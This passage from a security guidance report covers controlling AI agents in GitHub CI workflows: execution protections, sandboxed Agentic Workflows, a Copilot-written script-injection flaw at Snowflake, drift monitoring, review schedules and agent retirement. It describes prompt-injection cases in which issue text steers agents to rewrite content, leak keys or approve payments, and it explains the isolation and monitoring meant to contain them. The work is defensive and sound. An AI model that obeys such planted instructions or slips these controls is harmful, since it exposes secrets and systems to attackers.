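By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub (2026) introduced workflow execution protections in June to let administrators restrict this. Actor rules list who may start a workflow, such as particular users, people with a certain role, GitHub Apps or Copilot. Event rules list the permitted triggers. GitHub checks both before a run begins.

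Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that the rules became generally available on 17 September 2026. They can now apply to a single workflow file, so Acme could allow the new-issue trigger only for its approved labelling workflow. A developer could still add an agent to another workflow, but a stranger couldn't start it by opening an issue. The rule would work even if the agent ran from a script step, because GitHub would refuse to start the whole workflow.

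These rules don't distinguish an agent from an ordinary script, so if Acme allows a trigger for a workflow that contains no agent, someone can later add an agent to that file. The rules also don't limit what an agent reads once someone on the list has started it. An actor rule that kept strangers out would make an agent pointless if its purpose is to answer them, as with Cline's bot.

After 2 December 2026, public repositories on GitHub can use the `pull_request_target` trigger only if a policy explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). The change protects against pull requests that gain access to secrets, but in most of the exposed AI workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, the untrusted text came from an issue.

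### GitHub's roadmap in December 2026

The rules and lockfiles were part of a security roadmap that GitHub published earlier in the year. Two other parts would help enforce approvals, but GitHub doesn't appear to have released either by early December.

| Control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Execution protections | Limit who and what can start a workflow | Generally available, 17 September 2026 |
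| Lockfiles | Fix the versions of actions and of the actions they call | Generally available, 28 October 2026 |
| Scoped secrets | Tie a secret to particular workflows, branches or environments | Planned |
| Network firewall | Limit the addresses that GitHub's own runners can contact | Planned |

At present, a secret belongs to a repository or an organisation, and a new workflow there can often use it. With scoped secrets, Acme could tie its model key to one approved workflow file, so a copy under another name wouldn't get the key. Scoped secrets wouldn't stop Copilot's command-line tool, which doesn't need a stored key.

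The firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so even someone with full control of the runner couldn't change it. It would also have a monitoring mode that links each network request to the workflow, job, step and command that made it. That would fill a large gap in the inventory, because a company's own network logs don't cover agents on GitHub's machines.

The package firewall that GitHub (2026) put into public preview in October checks software downloads for malware, known flaws and suspiciously recent releases. Claude Code is a legitimate package, so those checks are unlikely to block it.

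A control may also be off even after GitHub has released it. Houwing points out that many of the new protections are optional for existing organisations. In 2023, for example, GitHub made the workflow token read-only by default only for new organisations and repositories. *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (LeMagIT, 2026) says that GitHub's measures will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts them. Anyone checking a company's controls should look at its settings rather than GitHub's announcements.

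### GitHub Agentic Workflows

The controls above decide whether an agent may run. GitHub Agentic Workflows instead restrict what it can do once it is running. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that they left public preview on 28 October 2026. Acme's labelling agent might look like this in the style of GitHub's examples:

```markdown
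---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, enhancement, question]
---
Read the new issue and choose one label for it.
```

The compiler turns this file into a workflow with several jobs. The agent's job can read the issue but can't change it, so the agent can only submit a proposed change, which GitHub calls a safe output. After the agent finishes, other steps check the proposal, and a separate job with write permission applies the label. Unlike the agent in the earlier labelling example, this one can't rewrite the issue's title, even if the issue contains instructions to do so.

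GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. There are four main protections:

- **Isolation.** The agent runs in its own container, and a firewall limits the internet addresses it can reach. It can read most of the runner's files, but empty folders cover selected locations.
- **No secrets within reach.** The model key is in a separate container, which adds it to the agent's requests and passes them to the vendor. Another container holds the credentials for the agent's tools.
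- **Vetted writes.** The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run. Software then removes secrets and unwanted content from the proposals, and a threat-detection job scans them.
- **Logging.** The system records the agent's network connections, model requests and tool calls, so that investigators can reconstruct a run that went wrong.

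These protections would have made the attack on Google's issue-sorting agent much harder, because an agent in this design shouldn't have any keys to publish.

These protections don't make an agent's output trustworthy. An attacker can still cause an agent to apply the wrong label, and an agent allowed to post comments can reveal whatever it has read, as Noma's researchers showed. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover write permissions an author grants directly or custom jobs an author adds.

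An approver should therefore look for those two things first. A company could quickly approve a request that contains neither if the agent reads only the repository it runs in. For a riskier agent, the author can require a person to approve each run's changes before the write job starts. The default spending limit of $10 per run also limits the bill if somebody gives the agent a very long text.

### What human review of AI-written changes achieves

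A pipeline that contains no agent can still become dangerous if an AI tool helps to write it. Snowflake, a cloud data company, had a workflow that sent new issues from one of its public repositories to Jira, its internal issue tracker. On 18 June 2026, a commit co-authored by Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that suggests code fixes, changed how the workflow handled an issue's title.

The old version stored the issue title in a variable, so the shell treated it as text. The new version inserted the title directly into a command, which let anyone with a GitHub account run commands on the runner by opening an issue. An automated tool from the security company Wiz found the flaw within five days (Nagli, 2026, *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*). The tool obtained a Jira credential that gave read access to Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug-bounty projects.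 Wiz reported the flaw on 23 June, and Snowflake restored the safe version and replaced the credential the same day.

Nagli's article promotes a Wiz product, and the finding that nobody else used the flaw comes from logs that outsiders can't check. The code change is easier to verify because it is in a public repository.

An allowlist, a pinned version or a lockfile would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in Snowflake's own script. The `CODEOWNERS` rule would have sent the change to a pipeline specialist for review, but two details might have reassured the reviewer. The new command cleaned up quotation marks in the title, but too late to help. The workflow also had a condition that seemed to limit who could start it, but the condition compared a bot's name with a field that is always empty for new issues, so anyone could start the workflow.

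Software is better at catching this kind of mistake. Inserting a title into a shell command is a well-known flaw that GitHub's security researchers described in 2021. Since April 2025, GitHub has offered automatic detection of script injection in workflow files (GitHub, 2025). A company could run such a scanner on every pull request that changes a workflow, and block the merge until someone has dealt with the findings. Testing the guard from an account with no special access would catch a condition that lets everyone through.

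A human reviewer can raise questions that a scanner can't, such as why a workflow that any stranger can start holds a credential that reads compliance records. If the credential had only been able to create Jira tickets, the same flaw would have done far less damage. A reviewer can also ask why safe code was removed. When an AI tool wrote the change, the submitter has to be able to answer, so Acme could require submitters to explain in their own words any change to triggers, permissions, secrets or the handling of outsiders' text.

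Nagli concludes that AI-written changes need the same analysis and scrutiny as changes by people. The Snowflake case supports that, but it doesn't show that AI tools make this mistake more often than people, who were writing the same flaw into workflows long before Copilot existed.

### Does strict approval drive agents out of sight?

A developer who expects a refusal or a three-week wait may try to bypass the procedure, for example by using a script step or a Copilot automation. A strict ban could therefore lead developers to replace an easily found agent with one that is harder to find.

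This objection is plausible, but it is hard to say how often the problem occurs. Agents in script steps have become much more common in public repositories, but no evidence links that rise to company bans.

An organisation can test a rule before enforcing it. GitHub's execution protections have an evaluate mode, which lets every workflow run but reports the runs that a rule would have blocked. Acme could use it to find the teams that depend on a trigger, talk to them and approve the agents worth keeping. According to Smith, GitHub's documentation lists evaluate mode only for the Enterprise Cloud plan. Companies without that plan can similarly set their own scan to warn about unapproved agents for a few months before it blocks them.

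GitHub took this approach with the `pull_request_target` rule. It began in evaluate mode, moved the enforcement date from 2 November to 2 December, and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks in between. The trials alone would have missed many workflows. A workflow that runs once a day on average, at random times, has a chance of 1 − e^(−4/24), or about 15%, of running at least once in those four hours, and one that runs once a week has a chance of about 2%. The reports from evaluate mode are a better guide because they cover a much longer period, but they also leave out workflows that didn't run during it.

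Observation works best if teams have a reason to register their agents. Acme could temporarily approve every existing agent whose owner registers it by a deadline, and promise a decision on simple requests within two working days. After the deadline, it could start blocking unregistered agents.

An agent that has a full shell and that strangers can start is too dangerous to leave running while its approval is discussed. Acme should switch it off on the day it is found. A notice period could leave it running for too long, since GitHub gave users at least ten weeks' notice of its new rule and Cline's issue bot existed for less time than that.

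## Reviewing agents again and retiring them

An approval covers an agent as it was at the time. The workflow file may stay the same for years while the code the agent calls, the keys it holds and the people who can reach it all change. Drift is a change in what an approved agent can do, or in who can reach it, since its last review.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries give an invented example of where drift can lead. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A second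 review could have caught the excessive access and the other agents' unapproved reliance on the purchasing agent.

### What changes behind an unchanged file

A scan that only compares workflow files will miss all of these changes:

| What changes | How it happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The action's code | The publisher points `v1` at newer code | Compare the commit in the latest run's log with the approved one |
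| The model | The vendor changes the default or withdraws a model | Compare the model in the log, and read the vendor's withdrawal notices |
| Instruction files | Someone edits `CLAUDE.md` or a prompt in another repository | Store a fingerprint (hash) of each file and compare it daily |
| Connected tools | A tool's provider adds a function or rewrites a description | Save the tools' names and descriptions and compare them |
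| Secrets | An administrator stores a more powerful key under the same name | Check when each secret last changed, then look up the new key's rights |
| Default permissions | An administrator widens the workflow token's default | Compare the organisation's and repository's settings |
| Who can reach it | A private repository becomes public, or more people get write access | Check the audit log and access lists |
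| The owner | The owner changes jobs or leaves | Match owners' names against the staff directory |

Moving version labels are common even in the vendors' own projects. Wang and colleagues reproduce workflows from OpenAI's and Google's repositories that call those companies' actions as `v1` and `v0`. Pinned actions need attention too, because someone has to read each update. The versions in security reports on Anthropic's action range from 1.0.78 to 1.0.185 within a year, which suggests about a hundred releases. That is too many to review every agent again after each one, so it makes more sense for one person to check each release once for all the teams that use the action.

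Tools are harder to compare because checking their names isn't enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A provider could therefore change an agent's behaviour by rewriting one tool's description. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly.

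A private repository becoming public is probably the most abrupt change. An agent that had read only colleagues' text may then read text from strangers, so its old risk rating no longer applies.

When an agent's owner leaves, the agent can still do everything it could before, but there may be nobody to answer the alerts. CNCF recommends that each inventory entry name both a business owner and a technical owner. If one leaves, the other can keep the agent under review until the company finds a replacement.

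Acme can check for most of these changes with a script that runs every night:

```
for each agent in the inventory:
    collect its current code, model, instructions, tools,
        secrets, permissions, reach and owner
    compare them with the values saved at the last review
    if a change gives the agent more authority or a wider reach:
        open a review, due within a week
    if strangers can now reach an agent that has a shell:
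        stop the agent first, then open the review
    if the agent has no current owner:
        ask the team to name one within a week
    if the script can't read one of the values:
        log it as "not checked"
```

The saved values should change only when someone completes a review. If the script replaced them every night, ten small changes over ten weeks could add up to a large one without setting off an alert.

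### Old templates and unanswered reports

Agents can also become a problem because nobody changes them. A team's copy of a template has no link to the original, so later fixes don't reach it. GitHub fixed its issue-summary template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 old copies still in use during the research for their May paper.

More than 100 workflows had copied the flawed Google example described earlier, or a close variant of it. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because Google fixed its example only after the researchers reported the flaw. Most of the copies are also probably not among the 496 cases the researchers confirmed as exploitable, since only 31 of those use Google's action.

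A report doesn't always lead to a fix. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 confirmed cases (31%), but the owners hadn't fixed them. Wang and colleagues don't give the dates of those reports, so some may have been recent.

The researchers then tried to report 187 of the new cases, choosing those in repositories with at least one star or one successful workflow run. For 102 (55%), they found no private channel for reporting a flaw, so they asked the owners to set one up and withheld the technical details. They sent full reports on the other 85.

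Owners had responded in 26 cases by publication. They had fixed the flaw in 21, accepted the report in three and only acknowledged it in two. These owners were probably more careful than average, but the result suggests that many owners would fix a flaw if a report reached them.

These repositories are all public, and some are small personal projects, so company practice may differ. A company can instruct a team to replace a file, and strangers usually can't reach its private repositories. But outside researchers can't report flaws in code they can't see, so a company has to look for old copies in its private repositories itself.

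An organisation can keep a list of templates with known flaws and search every workflow file for a distinctive line from each. It should switch on private reporting for its public repositories and name someone to read the reports. It should also keep its scanner's rules up to date, since Wang and colleagues warn that outdated descriptions of actions can make their tool miss cases.

### Review by date and review on change

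Companies already do similar regular checks on user accounts and on equipment and software. Both checks are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its account control, AC-2, requires an organisation to review accounts at a set interval and to notify account managers when it no longer needs an account, or when the user leaves or changes jobs.

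The inventory control, *CM-8 System Component Inventory*, likewise requires a review at a set interval. NIST supplements it with a requirement to update the inventory whenever someone installs, removes or updates a component. NIST leaves the organisation to choose each review interval.

A pipeline agent often has no account of its own, so a company that applies AC-2 literally will leave it out. The company can instead treat the agent's inventory record as its account. NIST gives four grounds for disabling an account, and each has an equivalent for agents:

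| Ground for disabling an account | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| The account has expired | The approval has passed its end date |
| It no longer belongs to anyone | The agent has no current owner |
| It breaks the organisation's policy | The agent has no approval, or has more authority than its approval allows |
| Nobody has used it for a set period | The agent hasn't run for a set period, such as 90 days |

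The last ground needs some care, because an agent that prepares release notes once a quarter can easily go 90 days without running. NIST makes an exception for rarely used accounts that an organisation keeps for special tasks. Acme could record how often it expects each agent to run and ask the owner before disabling an inactive one.

An end date also stops an agent that everybody has forgotten. NIST similarly recommends that systems automatically remove or disable temporary accounts after a fixed time. CNCF recommends time-limited access for agents that change live systems without a person's approval. An agent could stop on the day of a release, however, so its owner should get a warning a few weeks before the end date.

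Scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by a change find different problems. A scheduled review can uncover a change that no alert covers, or an agent that works as designed but produces output nobody reads any more. However, a dangerous change made the day after a quarterly review can go unnoticed for three months. A review triggered by a change can happen within days, but only if something detects the change.

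Both types can miss a flaw that was there from the start, like the one in Anthropic's guard. A company therefore also needs to review the affected agents when a vendor or researcher reports a new weakness.

CM-2 is NIST's control for a system's approved configuration. Under it, an organisation reviews the configuration at a set interval, after any installation or upgrade, and in other circumstances that it defines, which could include a newly reported flaw.

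Official guidance specific to agents is less detailed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the list of registered agents with those running, and denying access to any that aren't on the list. They also recommend logging changes in privileges and auditing regularly for drift, but don't give an interval.

NIST is preparing versions of its catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed neither as published. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) For now, companies have to choose their own review intervals.

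### Two schedules for 150 agents

Suppose that Acme has 150 agents and that each review takes 30 minutes. It could review them all every quarter, or it could set the schedule by risk and also review agents that change:

| Schedule | Reviews a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| **All 150 agents quarterly** | **600** | **300** |
| 20 high-risk agents quarterly | 80 | 40 |
| 50 medium-risk agents yearly | 50 | 25 |
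| 10 changed agents a month | 120 | 60 |
| **Total by risk and change** | **250** | **125** |

The second schedule saves 175 hours a year. It may also improve the reviews, because someone who has to complete 600 of them is likely to start approving agents without looking closely.

Its main weakness is that the other 80 agents have no scheduled review. If the 120 change reviews fall at random across all 150 agents, each agent gets an average of 0.8 a year. An agent's chance of getting none in a year is e^(−0.8), or 45%, so about 36 of the 80 would go a year without a review, and about 16 would go two years. These agents might still be harmless, but Acme would be relying on old risk ratings and its alerts.

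Acme can reduce this risk with a ten-minute yearly check of each of the 80 agents. Someone would compare the agent's current settings with its record and ask the owner whether the team still needs it. That adds about 13 hours, for a total of 138.

The new total is still less than half the cost of quarterly reviews, but whether it protects Acme as well depends on the alerts. Under the quarterly schedule, a change that happens at a random time waits about 46 days for a review on average. Under the cheaper one, suppose that a change waits seven days if an alert catches it and 182 days, half a year, if it has to wait for a yearly check. If the alerts catch a share d of all changes, the average wait in days is:

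7d + 182(1 − d)

This is about 25 days if the alerts catch 90% of changes, but 77 days if they catch only 60%. The two schedules have the same average when the alerts catch about 78%. The true figure is slightly lower, because the 20 high-risk agents still get quarterly reviews. The average also gives every change equal weight, although a new shell matters far more than a new model. If Acme doesn't know what share of changes its alerts catch, it should keep quarterly reviews for more of its agents until it has tested the alerts.

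The estimate of ten changed agents a month could also be far too low. If Acme leaves its actions on moving labels, one new release could change 100 agents in a day. Reviewing each agent separately would take 50 hours, which is another reason to check each release centrally.

### What to do in half an hour

A re-review needs to end in a decision to keep the agent as it is, reduce its authority or retire it. The owner makes that decision, but if the agent is high-risk, whoever originally approved it should agree. A reviewer who only confirms that the record is accurate may leave a dangerous agent running.

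The reviewer can start with the agent's recent runs. If an agent has permission to edit files but hasn't edited one in six months, Acme can probably remove that permission. If it posts a summary on every pull request and nobody can remember using one, the team probably doesn't need the agent.

The reviewer next compares the current settings with the approved ones and looks at anything new that uses the agent's output. For example, a label that once helped people sort issues may now start a deployment. If strangers might be able to reach the agent, the reviewer should also retest the guard from an account with no special access.

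The reviewer then records the decision, the date, the exact versions and a new end date. If the agent keeps an unusual permission, the reviewer should also record why. NIST similarly recommends including approved deviations in an inventory, so that the next reviewer can tell a deliberate exception from a mistake.

### How to retire an agent

Deleting an agent's workflow file doesn't revoke its keys or remove its copies, but many teams may do nothing more. The file histories that Ogenrwot and colleagues traced show when agents disappeared from public repositories, but not whether anyone revoked their keys. When an agent disappears between two scans, Acme should therefore treat the disappearance as a retirement that someone still has to finish.

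Suppose that Dana Ruiz has moved to another team and nobody reads the summaries that her old agent posts in `acme/shop`. Acme can retire the agent in four steps:

1. **Stop the trigger.** GitHub lets a team disable a whole workflow without editing it. Here, that would also stop the project's tests, which run in the same file, so Acme removes only the step that calls the agent. It also cancels any run still in progress.
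2. **Revoke keys and app access.** Acme revokes the key behind `SUMMARY_KEY` with Anthropic, then deletes the secret from GitHub. Deleting only the secret would leave the key working for anyone who had copied it. Acme then checks that the old key fails, a test that would have shown Cline it had deleted the wrong token. If the agent used a hosted app, Acme also removes the repository from the app's access list.
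3. **Remove copies.** Acme deletes the `summarise` folder from `main` and from any release branches. It searches other repositories for workflows that call the folder or contain a copy of it, and checks the templates that teams use for new projects.
4. **Confirm by rescanning.** Acme runs the static scan again on every branch in scope, and checks later network logs and bills for signs of the agent. It marks the record "retired" but keeps it, so that a later scan can recognise the agent if someone restores it.

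Before the first step, the owner should find out what depends on the agent. If a branch rule requires the agent's check to pass, for example, stopping it could block every pull request. Acme could leave a low-risk agent switched off for two weeks before deleting its files, in case another team needs it.

If an attacker may have reached the agent, Acme should revoke its keys immediately, even if that breaks other jobs, and save the logs before deleting anything.

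A shared key makes retirement harder. If 40 agents use one company-wide model key and Acme wants to retire one of them, it can't revoke the key without stopping the other 39, so it first has to give them new keys. Separate keys take more work at the start, but they let a company cut off one agent at a time. CNCF recommends recording in the inventory how to revoke each agent's access, so that nobody has to work it out during an emergency.

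Copilot automations are visible only to their creators, so the company should ask departing employees to list and delete theirs when they return their laptops.

### Measuring whether the programme works

The number of completed reviews is easy to report, but it doesn't show whether they made anything safer. Acme could use these measures instead:

| Measure | Acme's result |
|---|---|
| Agents in a hand-checked sample that were already in the inventory | 25 of 30 |
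| Agents whose named owner confirms the role | 141 of 150 |
| High-risk reviews completed on time | 76 of 80 |
| Planted changes that set off an alert | 18 of 20 |
| Reviews that reduced an agent's authority or retired it | 30 of 250 |
| Time needed to stop an agent in a drill | 25 minutes |
| Retired agents whose old key still worked | 1 of 12 |

The first result, from the random hand check described earlier, matters most because the others cover only agents that Acme knows about. To get the second result, Acme should ask the owners directly, since the person named in a record may never have heard of the agent.

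Acme can test its alerts by making harmless changes, such as adding a comment to an instruction file or storing a fake key in a test repository, without telling the people who respond to the alerts. If Acme catches 18 of 20 changes, the true detection rate could still be as low as 68% at the 95% confidence level, which is below the 78% at which the cheaper schedule breaks even. If it catches 54 of 60, the lower limit rises to about 79%.

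It is better to read a sample of review decisions than to set a quota for how many reviews must lead to a change. A target of 20% would encourage reviewers to remove permissions that an agent needs. There is no correct share, but if none of 250 reviews has led to a change, reviewers are probably approving agents without checking them.

Acme should act on the last result whatever the percentage. One working key out of 12 means someone skipped a step or revoked the wrong key, so Acme should check every other agent retired in the same way. For public repositories, it should also measure how long it takes to answer an outside report of a flaw and to fix it.

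NIST recommends using such results to adjust how often an organisation checks its systems. If the 50 yearly reviews find several changes that the alerts missed, Acme should review those agents more often and fix the alerts. If they find none, the alerts could still have missed a change in up to about 6% of similar agents, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for agents that can only add labels, but probably not for agents that can publish a release.
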